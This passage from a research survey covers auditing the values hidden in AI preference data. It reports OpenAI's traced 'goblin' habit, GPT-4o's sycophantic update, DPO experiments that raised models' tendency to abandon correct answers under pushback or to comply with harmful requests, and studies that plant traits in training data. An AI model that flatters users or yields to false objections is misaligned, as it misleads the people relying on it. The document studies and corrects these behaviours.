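Shuffling the labels doesn't catch an applier that picks whichever response it already favors. Its picks would match shuffled labels about half the time, so "select the more empathetic response" would correctly appear worthless. On the real labels, the same principle could still score 73% because the applier's own preferences agree with them. To detect this, the auditor can add decoy principles that sound flattering but have no plausible connection with the pairs, and check whether they also score well.

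### Counting every principle tested

Suppose an extractor tests 400 principles, the number of candidates in Findeis and colleagues' search for biases, and none of them reflects a value in the data. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 20 will still pass by chance (400 × 0.05). If the auditor reports only those 20, readers will see 20 apparently significant values that aren't in the data.

With 400 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 400 = 0.000125. Suppose a principle votes on 500 pairs and matches 280 labels (56%). The probability of doing at least that well by tossing a coin is about 0.004. That would be good evidence for a single principle chosen in advance, but it is far above the corrected threshold. Among 400 principles that match labels only by chance and vote independently, one or two would typically do as well, and the probability that at least one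 would is about 80%. A principle would need about 292 matches (58.4%) to pass.

ICAI ranks principles by net score and doesn't test their statistical significance. It would therefore probably still return a full constitution if the labels were shuffled, and the top principle could easily be 56% or 57% accurate on the pairs used to select it.

Testing on fresh pairs largely solves this problem. If the auditor chooses five principles using one part of the data and tests them on another, the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, and a principle that matches 280 of 500 labels in the second part now passes. This threshold is valid only if the auditor doesn't choose different principles after seeing the second result. Without a second part, the auditor has to correct for every candidate tested, including those from abandoned prompts and settings.

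Bonferroni can be too strict when many candidates are near-duplicates, because it counts 50 versions of "be concise" as 50 separate tests. Auditors can instead record the best score among all the candidates in each shuffled run and require a principle's score on the real data to beat 95% of those best scores. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares real features with "knockoffs" to limit the share of false discoveries in SAEs with thousands of features. Knockoffs are artificial counterparts that imitate the features' statistical relationships but carry no extra information about the outcome.

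Auditors can check that their correction works by counting how often the whole procedure finds anything in shuffled data. *Measured or Real?* (2026) shuffled each of four benchmarks 200 times so that all the models were equally good. Its procedure reported at least one false difference between models in 5% to 7% of the shuffles, close to the intended 5%.

More data reduces the role of luck but not the extractor's bias. With 13,000 votes, a principle needs an accuracy of only about 51.6% to pass even the significance threshold of 0.000125. An applier that slightly favours responses people also like could easily produce that accuracy. Statistical significance in a large dataset therefore doesn't show that a preference is important, or even that the applier measured the right trait.

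### Changing the seed, embedding and model

A principle that disappears when the auditor reruns the extractor is weak evidence of a stable value in the data. Findeis and colleagues ran ICAI with six seeds on the original AlpacaEval labels. Three of the six constitutions included principles favouring verbose or redundant responses, and one included a principle favouring concise responses. An auditor who ran ICAI only once could have reported either preference.

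Movva and colleagues tested WIMHF by training a second SAE with a different random seed and, separately, by replacing OpenAI's embedding model with ModernBERT. They matched each feature to the one in the other run with the most similar description, and concluded that the features are not artefacts of the seed or embedding.

Most of the printed matches support this. For example, one run's feature for mentions of physical harm, punishment or death corresponds to the other run's feature for harming others or causing suffering. Other matches are looser. One feature concerns withholding instructions for harmful or rude actions, but its closest counterpart with ModernBERT is about brief answers that lack detail. An auditor would draw different conclusions about the annotators from those two descriptions.

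The evidence is also limited because Movva and colleagues ran both checks only on HH-RLHF and printed five matched pairs for each, without an overall score. Every feature has a closest match, even in an unrelated list, so the similarities need a baseline. For example, the researchers could have matched the HH-RLHF features to features from Reddit and checked whether those pairs were much less similar. The researchers also don't report changing the language model that names the features, although another model might describe the same feature differently.

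Replacing the language model is a harder test than changing the seed. Clifford and colleagues found that different models often generate different principles and apply the same principle differently. But agreement between models doesn't prove that a principle came from the data. Models from different companies are trained on similar text and similar human feedback, so they may share assumptions about what annotators value. If three models independently generate "select the more helpful response", their similar training may be the reason. The agreement is stronger evidence that the principle came from the data if none of the models generates it when the labels are shuffled.

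### Comparing with evidence the extractor never saw

Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a response. WIMHF doesn't use these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could compare them with WIMHF's features. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the four features active in the pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features.

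The second figure is essential because it shows how lenient GPT-5 was, matching a third of the explanations to features that weren't active. If the four features in each set match independently, the totals imply that each active feature had about a 21% chance of a match, roughly twice the 10% chance for each inactive one. Every feature matched at least 32 explanations, and the most any feature matched was 866.

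In one match, an annotator chose a response because its list format made a route easier to follow, and the active feature was about lists. In one mismatch, an annotator praised a comparison of design software for making clear which operating system a program needed, but the feature was about impersonal, analytical descriptions.

The baseline may have been too easy to beat. An inactive feature can be about a subject that neither response mentions, such as food in a conversation about careers, so a judge can reject it on topic alone. Comparing against explanations from other pairs on the same subject would be a stricter test. Also, because the SAE learns without labels, a match suggests that a feature describes a difference people notice, but not that WIMHF has correctly estimated how much they like it.

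If a dataset doesn't include explanations for its preferences, an auditor can collect some. For *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), three engineers reviewed 30 samples from each dataset and wrote detailed reasons for preferring one response. The researchers used a language model to combine these reasons into general criteria, alongside criteria that GPT-4o had proposed from 90 samples. An auditor can compare the engineers' list with GPT-4o's, although a model's wording can still influence the combined version.

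Auditors can also check extracted principles against the labelling instructions. HH-RLHF's annotators were supposed to choose the more helpful response in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 100 pairs in each part and tested them on 1,000 other pairs from each. All the harmlessness constitutions included principles against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness ones often focused on a helpful tone and engaging the user. On the part it was extracted from, each kind of constitution outperformed GPT-4o-mini given no principles, but neither kind worked well on the other part.

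The researchers used the same extractor for both parts, so it can't be the only source of the difference. But the labels may not be the source either. The harmlessness part consists of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and an extractor could infer from the conversations alone that annotators wanted to avoid illegal advice. HH-RLHF is also well known, so the extractor's training data may have included descriptions of it. A better comparison would use the same pairs with two sets of labels, made under different unpublished instructions.

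### A protocol for an audit

An auditor could combine these controls in the following order.

1. **Fix the procedure and divide the data.** Record the models, prompts, embeddings, seeds and thresholds before looking at any results. Set aside test pairs, and keep pairs that share a prompt on the same side of the split. Report the number of pairs and annotators on each side, and the labelling instructions if they are available.

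2. **Plant rules in a copy of the data.** Relabel some real pairs by known rules of different strengths, including one that goes against common preferences, and add some random errors. Report which rules the extractor named correctly and the weakest one it found.

3. **Extract principles with several seeds.** Five runs are a reasonable minimum. Report every candidate tested and how many runs produced each principle that survived.

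4. **Repeat the whole extraction on shuffled labels.** Use at least 19 shuffles, and allow the discoverer to answer that it sees no rule. Report how many principles each run returned, their best scores, and any that also appeared in the real runs.

5. **Test the surviving principles on the reserved pairs.** Add a few decoy principles without telling the applier which they are. Report coverage, accuracy, a confidence interval and the corrected threshold for each principle, with the number of tests behind the correction.

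6. **Measure what the constitution adds.** Have the same executor label the reserved pairs with no principles, with a constitution from shuffled labels and with the real constitution. Report all three scores and the difference in numbers of pairs. Then repeat the extraction with flipped labels, and compare the result with simply inverting the executor's default choices.

7. **Replace the models.** Rerun discovery and application with a model from another company. Report which principles reappeared, and whether any changed from preferred to rejected.

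8. **Compare the results with outside evidence.** Use annotators' explanations or labelling instructions that the extractor never received, and have people check a sample of the matches. Report the match rate beside the rate for explanations taken from other pairs on the same subject. Publish the principles that failed any of these tests as well, and name the test each one failed.

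## Are the extracted principles the annotators' real reasons?

A principle can pass all these tests and still not be any annotator's reason for choosing a response. For example, if annotators chose the more polite response and it was usually longer, the data would show a preference for longer responses even if no annotator noticed the length.

### Predicting a judge without describing one

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI auditors did. In a method called policy capturing, a researcher shows a judge many cases, each described by a few cues, and regresses the judge's ratings on the cues. The fitted weights summarise the judge's "policy". Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace the method to Hammond's work on how clinicians use information. Auditors do much the same when they regress preference labels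 on traits or sparse features.

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the approach and its main weakness. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rated them again several days later. A weighted sum of the nine correlated at 0.948 with Judge 15's ratings and at 0.829 with Judge 18's. The judges were not perfectly consistent: their first and second ratings correlated at 0.876 and 0.836, respectively. After correcting for this, the weighted sum accounted for practically all the consistent variation in Judge 15's ratings and about 82% of it in Judge 18's.

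Hoffman warned that even if a model predicted a judge's ratings perfectly, that wouldn't mean anyone had "discovered" the judge's mental process. For positive scores, the formulas X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) always give the same answer, so the ratings can't show which one the judge uses. Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula describes both minerals correctly but incompletely.

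Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues by how much each mattered to them. Judge 18's points closely matched the fitted weights, but Judge 15's differed noticeably on three cues, even though the weighted sum predicted their judgements almost perfectly. In another study, a psychologist described an elaborate way of judging sociability, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and only when both were extreme. A model built on this description correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That may be true, but *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) later reanalysed a well-known set of clinicians' judgements and found that nonlinear models fitted them better than the linear one.

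Auditors of preference data are in a worse position than Hoffman was. His judges saw only the scores, so nothing else about the cases could have consistently affected their ratings. Annotators read whole texts, but the auditor has only the cues that the extractor picked out, so the annotators may have responded to something it missed.

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate how harmful 150 prompts were, then regressed the ratings on features that language models had marked in the prompts. With the other features held constant, "child harm" raised the ratings and "psychological harm" lowered them. The researchers attribute this to people giving more weight to immediate, tangible dangers. Presumably nobody thought a prompt less harmful because it might cause psychological harm, so the negative coefficient can't be a rater's reason, though it may still help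 to predict ratings.

### Asking people for their reasons

Annotators may not be able to give their real reasons when asked. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people often can't report accurately on what influenced them. In one experiment it describes, people wrote essays arguing against their own views, and their attitudes shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new attitude, unaware that it had changed.

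Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by remembering how they made it. They thought these explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If so, an annotator who chose an answer for its accuracy will probably say so, but one who was swayed by its length may also say it was accurate, because that sounds like a better reason.

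This account is influential but not settled. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called the original article's legacy mixed, because psychologists cited it constantly but no research programme had continued its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the article's best-known study, on how people chose stockings, misidentify what introspection was supposed to reveal.

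Annotators' explanations are therefore useful evidence of their reasons, but they can be wrong. ICAI's discoverer generates principles that would plausibly explain a choice, and Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own choices the same way. If a principle matches an annotator's explanation, both may have come from the same common-sense idea of what makes an answer good rather than from the annotator's actual reason.

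### When several explanations fit equally well

Different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well. Findeis and colleagues compare this to the Rashomon effect in statistics, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Suppose that in every pair of a dataset the longer response is also the more polite one, and annotators choose it 80% of the time. An auditor enters both traits into a joint regression like the earlier one for length and formatting, with coefficients β₁ for length and β₂ for politeness. The two traits always have the same value, so only the sum of the coefficients affects the predictions, and the best-fitting sum is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Any two numbers with that sum will do:

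| β₁ (length) | β₂ (politeness) | Longer, politer response wins | Longer, ruder response would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 80% | 50% |
| 3.00 | −1.61 | 80% | 99% |

All four rows fit the labels equally well, including the last, which describes annotators who dislike politeness. Their predictions differ only for pairs that the dataset doesn't contain. Real traits rarely coincide perfectly, but quite different weights can still predict well. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* found that weighting every cue equally is a robust way to predict outcomes.

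Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what comparisons contain in general. For a prompt x and responses y and y′, the data encode one quantity:

ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

P(x, y, y′) is how often the data contain prompt x with y preferred and y′ rejected. If y won 30 comparisons with y′ and lost 10, ω is 0.75. Two sets of reasons that produce the same probabilities are indistinguishable from labels alone.

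Reward models usually go further and assume a single score per response. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such scores exist whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. The score is then

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the response's frequencies among preferred and rejected responses. A response that makes up 6% of the preferred ones and 2% of the rejected ones scores log 3, or about 1.1. Developers can create this situation deliberately by having one model write "good" responses and another write "bad" ones. The score then measures how the two models' outputs differ. It looks like any other measure of quality, but no annotator's reasons went into it.

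### Why sustainability lost

The 34-point penalty for emphasising sustainability in Community Alignment shows how hard it is to choose between explanations. Movva and colleagues attribute it to irrelevance, based mainly on the response pairs they examined. One user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response began by insisting on sustainable fashion and recommended renting or thrift shopping. Another wanted to build a first website, and the rejected response advised considering its environmental impact. Both times, the annotator preferred a response that simply answered the question.

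Irrelevance explains these examples well. A dislike of being lectured would also explain them, and they don't rule out hostility to environmentalism. The three explanations are hard to separate for the same reason that length and politeness are. The dataset's creators had prompted the model for diverse values, so it probably brought up the environment whether or not the question called for it.

Most of the annotators were centrist or left-leaning, so hostility is unlikely to be the main explanation, but politics may still have played some part. The size of the penalty differed significantly between political groups and between countries, though this doesn't show that any group favoured such responses. The groups might also disagree about when sustainability is relevant, in which case irrelevance could explain these differences too.

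An auditor could learn more from prompts about the environment, such as a request for ways to cut household emissions. On these prompts, the penalty should disappear or become an advantage if irrelevance explains it, but should remain if annotators dislike the subject itself.

### Changing one thing at a time

A more general test is to change only one attribute of a response and ask annotators again. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a cautious answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa to the answer "Jacob Zuma". The auditor changes only the name in the cautious answer, so that both answers are wrong, and shows this version to a random half of a new group. If only 40% of them choose it, correctness accounted for 40 percentage points of the preference in this comparison. The auditor can then restore the name and remove the advice to check a recent source. If 78% still prefer the answer, the advice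 had little effect.

Such an experiment identifies what affected people's choices, which is not quite the same as what they were thinking. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the protocol for a study of doctors, makes this distinction. The study will vary the cues systematically across invented patients and fit a regression to the doctors' judgements. The regression should show which cues affected those judgements, but not necessarily what a doctor had in mind.

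Edits rarely change only one thing. Removing a caution also shortens the answer, and adding a sentence to restore the length introduces new content. When Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed models to write more assertively, other features of the responses may also have changed.

An edit may also fail to change what it was supposed to. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from completely benign to clearly harmful while keeping the core meaning. Among the 150 prompts they selected, the intended level of harm had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with people's ratings. The 150 included at most two versions of any original prompt, so the correlation is mostly across prompts on different subjects, and versions of the same prompt may have followed the intended order better. Even so, a researcher who relied on the intended levels would often have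 been wrong. It is safer to have separate readers check what each edit changed, and to include some rewrites that should change nothing, to show the effect of rewriting itself.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at rewordings of this second kind. They found three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent and compared each person's scores for the two versions. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale.

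In the most dramatic pair, about sabotaging a nuclear reactor, one person rated one version 100 and the other 0. But the average rating also fell from 79.6 to 64.7, and the lower-rated version mentioned maximising power output, which some people may have read as a less sinister aim. A single researcher had decided which prompts were equivalent. The pair about reverse-engineering an app is better evidence of instability, and it shows that an average can stay stable when many individual ratings change. Its two versions had almost the same average rating (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22% of people gave them scores more than 30 points apart.

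### Labels without a preference behind them

If the same person's answer changes this easily, there may be no reason for an auditor to find. Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, answers people give without having an opinion. The idea comes from a 1964 study in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Next are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the wording or context brings to mind. These contain some information but may not carry over to other contexts. At the other end are genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and under rewording. Some labels also result from mistakes, such as misreading the task.

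The proposed diagnostics are to repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the responses, and compare a person's answers to related items. These checks can't catch people who consistently interpret the question in their own way. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent and still disagree, and it may take interviews to find out why.

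The researchers collected 44 cases of inconsistent scoring from PRISM, in which the same person gave identical exchanges with the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

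The researchers had selected only inconsistent cases, so the 25 cases don't mean that 57% of PRISM's labels are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on content, and a large swing in the score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude partly because a greeting seemed to offer nothing to have a preference about. But PRISM's participants rated four models per turn, according to Movva and colleagues, so some of these swings may have occurred because a greeting deserved a lower score beside three better ones.

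Filtering out inconsistent annotators seems to flip the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for fewer prompts than the 18.6% Ghafouri and colleagues report. They divided PluriHarms raters at the median level of inconsistency, repeatedly drew panels of five from each half, and compared their verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) with the more consistent half and for 11 (7.3%) with the less consistent half. Together these make 18.7%, so the headline figure is probably their sum. If so, removing the less consistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts.

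The measure of "inconsistency" is also unusual because it compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. A rater who scores a mild privacy question 10 and a plan for stalking someone 95 may look inconsistent, though both scores are reasonable. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter may have changed verdicts mainly by keeping stricter raters. Inconsistency also varied more between themes than between people, so removing people is an imprecise way to reduce it.

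Repeating items is still worthwhile, and it is cheap. By the researchers' estimate, repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost of annotation. The repeats also limit what an auditor can expect of any principle. Suppose an annotator makes the same choice 80% of the time when a pair comes up again, and on every pair has the same probability p of making their more usual choice. Then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

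which gives p ≈ 0.89. Even a perfect description of this annotator's preferences would match only about 89% of the labels. For an annotator who repeats only 50% of choices, p is 0.5 and there is no rule to recover.

### Rules that belong to nobody

Even when every annotator has stable, genuine preferences, the majority labels can fail to match any annotator's ranking. Suppose three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one.

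No set of scores can represent this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then recovers the closest probabilities that scores can represent, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, the reward model gives the three responses equal scores, although every annotator had a clear favourite.

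An extracted principle can hide disagreement in the same way. Movva and colleagues therefore fitted a version of their regression to Community Alignment in which each annotator a has a separate coefficient:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βₐz + γℓ), with βₐ ~ N(β, τ²)

The annotators' coefficients for each feature follow a bell curve with mean β and standard deviation τ, so a larger τ means more disagreement. By this measure, annotators disagreed most about responses written in paragraphs instead of lists, where β was −0.37 and τ was 0.42. The next largest τ was 0.22.

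The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, against the majority. This seems to be the share of the fitted bell curve above zero (about 19% with the rounded figures) rather than a headcount, so it includes people with hardly any preference. Someone one standard deviation above the mean, for example, would have a coefficient of only 0.05. The differences between annotators do seem real, because adjusting this one coefficient for each annotator improved predictions on conversations the model hadn't seen, though only slightly, by at most 1.1 points of AUC.

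The same arithmetic, applied to sustainability (mean −0.28, standard deviation 0.22), implies that about 10% of annotators tended to favour responses that emphasised it. The generalisation "annotators dislike talk of sustainability" would misdescribe those annotators, even if it were true of the rest.

Sorting annotators into demographic groups solves only part of the problem. In Li and colleagues' data, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. In a separate model, features of the prompts explained 27%. Prompts were likely to explain more because they ranged from harmless to dangerous. Still, a rule that fits a group on average, such as one from the PRISM group constitutions,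 may misdescribe many of its members. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could look through the principles that fit the data well and pick one that supports a prejudice about a group. Their software displays a warning about misinterpretation whenever it generates a constitution.

### When the annotators' reasons don't matter

Developers may reply that they don't need to know why annotators chose as they did, since a model can learn a pattern that correlates with the choices even if it wasn't the reason for them. Findeis and colleagues argue that the apparent preference for verbose answers in AlpacaEval may warrant investigation, and perhaps cleaning the data, even if no annotator consciously preferred verbose answers.

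That is a good reply when the question is what a dataset could teach a model, but it doesn't settle what a particular model will learn. If longer answers are always the more polite ones, a reward model could end up with any of the four combinations of coefficients in the table, depending on the base model and the training method. Testing the model on more pairs from the same dataset won't show which combination it learned, because all four predict the same choices on those pairs. The auditor has to write pairs in which the longer answer is the ruder one and see which answer the model scores higher.

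## What happens when a hidden preference is traced and removed from training?

ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI traced this habit in its finished models back to the reward that had encouraged it, and described the investigation in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

### From a word count to a reward

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the company to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

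GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personality settings. One setting, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", which made the word about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78). If the model had picked up an internet fashion, mentions should have been spread more evenly across settings.

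The prompt explained part of this, but mentions had also increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

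Comparing outputs for the same task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for goblins. But an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To isolate the word's effect, OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with something duller and scored the same answer again. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention such a test or give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits the percentage is 21 (16 of 21), and chance alone would produce a result at least that high only about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The reward encouraged goblins whether it responded to the word or to the style around it.

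### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from 100 to 300 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 2 to 6 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread to answers without the prompt. This is plausible, since the same model weights produce both kinds of answer, but another reward that favoured creatures everywhere could have produced the same pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test.

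The habit could also spread when the models' answers were reused for training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, which earlier models often write. Once answers with goblins enter the examples, the next model can learn the habit without the Nerdy prompt or its reward. That model then produces more such answers for later training. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but judged most uses of "frog" legitimate.

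OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing the creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it still had the habit. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). The instruction suppresses the words but doesn't remove the learned habit, and OpenAI published a command for removing the instruction.

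The evidence for what caused the preference is stronger than the evidence that changing the training removed it. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but they would have fallen even without a change to training, because that setting produced most of them. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely without the reward and the examples that were filtered out.

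### Why deference is harder to trace

OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward because a program can count uses of the word, and because the company had access to the personality settings, the training outputs, the scores from each reward and the fine-tuning data. An outsider could have noticed the goblins but couldn't have traced them. Deference to users would be harder to trace, even for OpenAI, because no particular word marks it and agreeing with a user is often right.

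OpenAI had run into this problem a year earlier. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

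OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. OpenAI solved the immediate problem by returning to an earlier version, which didn't require knowing the cause.

Several checks had missed the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update.

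The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a sycophantic model will score well on both the trial and the reward. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as whether the model kept to a correct answer when a user objected.

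In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then challenged the answers with 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data, switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% afterwards. Most of the increase came from a set of 125,000 preference pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

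Reading the pairs wouldn't have revealed this. The researchers searched the full dataset of about 260,000 pairs and found only 11 in which a user corrected the model on a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. An audit of expressed preferences would correctly report that the labels discourage false agreement, but this would be a bad prediction of what the model learned.

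Filtering didn't help either. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most related to the behaviour, and the model remained about as sycophantic as before. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the data. Reversing every label in the Qwen set reduced the rate from 35% to 0.6%, but a developer is unlikely to want to train a model to prefer the weaker model's answers.

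The researchers suggest choosing preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. Across 15 further training runs, the ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger source models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the difference in size may account for some of this relationship. The experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of multiple-choice test.

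### Flipping 1,000 votes

Editing the labels works better when an auditor can identify the pairs responsible. WIMHF showed that Chatbot Arena voters disliked refusals, even when the other response was unsafe. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model, based on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, on the original votes and on the edited ones.

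On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 of them flipped. Guessing would give 25%, so the original model had learned to favour unsafe answers. The model trained with the flipped votes was still wrong more than half the time. Its scores on other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval, which makes a large loss unlikely but doesn't exclude a small one.

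This experiment changed a small reward model, not a deployed assistant. A developer would still have to use the edited reward model, usually alongside other rewards, to train a language model, then check how it answers users. The language model might also start refusing harmless requests.

### Following the edit into a language model

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports the results of editing preference data and retraining the language model OLMo 2 7B. During its original DPO training, the model had begun to comply with some harmful requests it previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

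The researchers adapted persona vectors to find the direction in the model's activations that separated complying from refusing. They ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched that direction. They then edited the data in three ways and repeated the DPO training each time.

| Edit | Reduction in harmful responses | Effect on other abilities |
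|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss found in mathematics, instruction following or willingness to answer harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
| Remove responses from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

The tests used 120 prompts that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. These tests are better evidence than a reward model's score because they measure what the language model writes. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to remove. The same ranking method failed when Blank and colleagues tried to filter out sycophancy with it, so its success here doesn't show that it would work for every value.

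Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, by altering 5% of its training examples. The traits included overconfidence, conflict avoidance and a habit called "Goblin Weave". The researchers then tried four remedies during training:

- removing the parts of the text that expressed the trait
- subtracting a score for the trait from the reward
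- pushing the model's internal activity towards the trait, so that training had less reason to add it
- adding a prompt that asked for the trait, then leaving the prompt out after training.

All four methods could substantially reduce the traits, but removing text was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits. This fits the contrast between goblins and deference.

The prompt's wording may explain how the last remedy could work even though, in the Nerdy case, a habit rewarded under one prompt spread to answers without it. The Nerdy prompt called for playfulness but didn't include goblins, so the model could have learned to mention them in general. With a prompt that explicitly requests goblins, the model may instead learn to mention them only when asked.

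Cleaning the data for the next round of training may also come too late to remove a preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings by fine-tuning them on survey answers. The copies ranged from siding with Republicans on every question to siding with Democrats on almost all of them. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers removed the leaning in every case. DPO on balanced answers changed the leanings little, and correcting an extreme one with DPO required a clear majority of answers from the other side. In some training sequences that included a third method, GRPO, no mixture of answers restored the balance.

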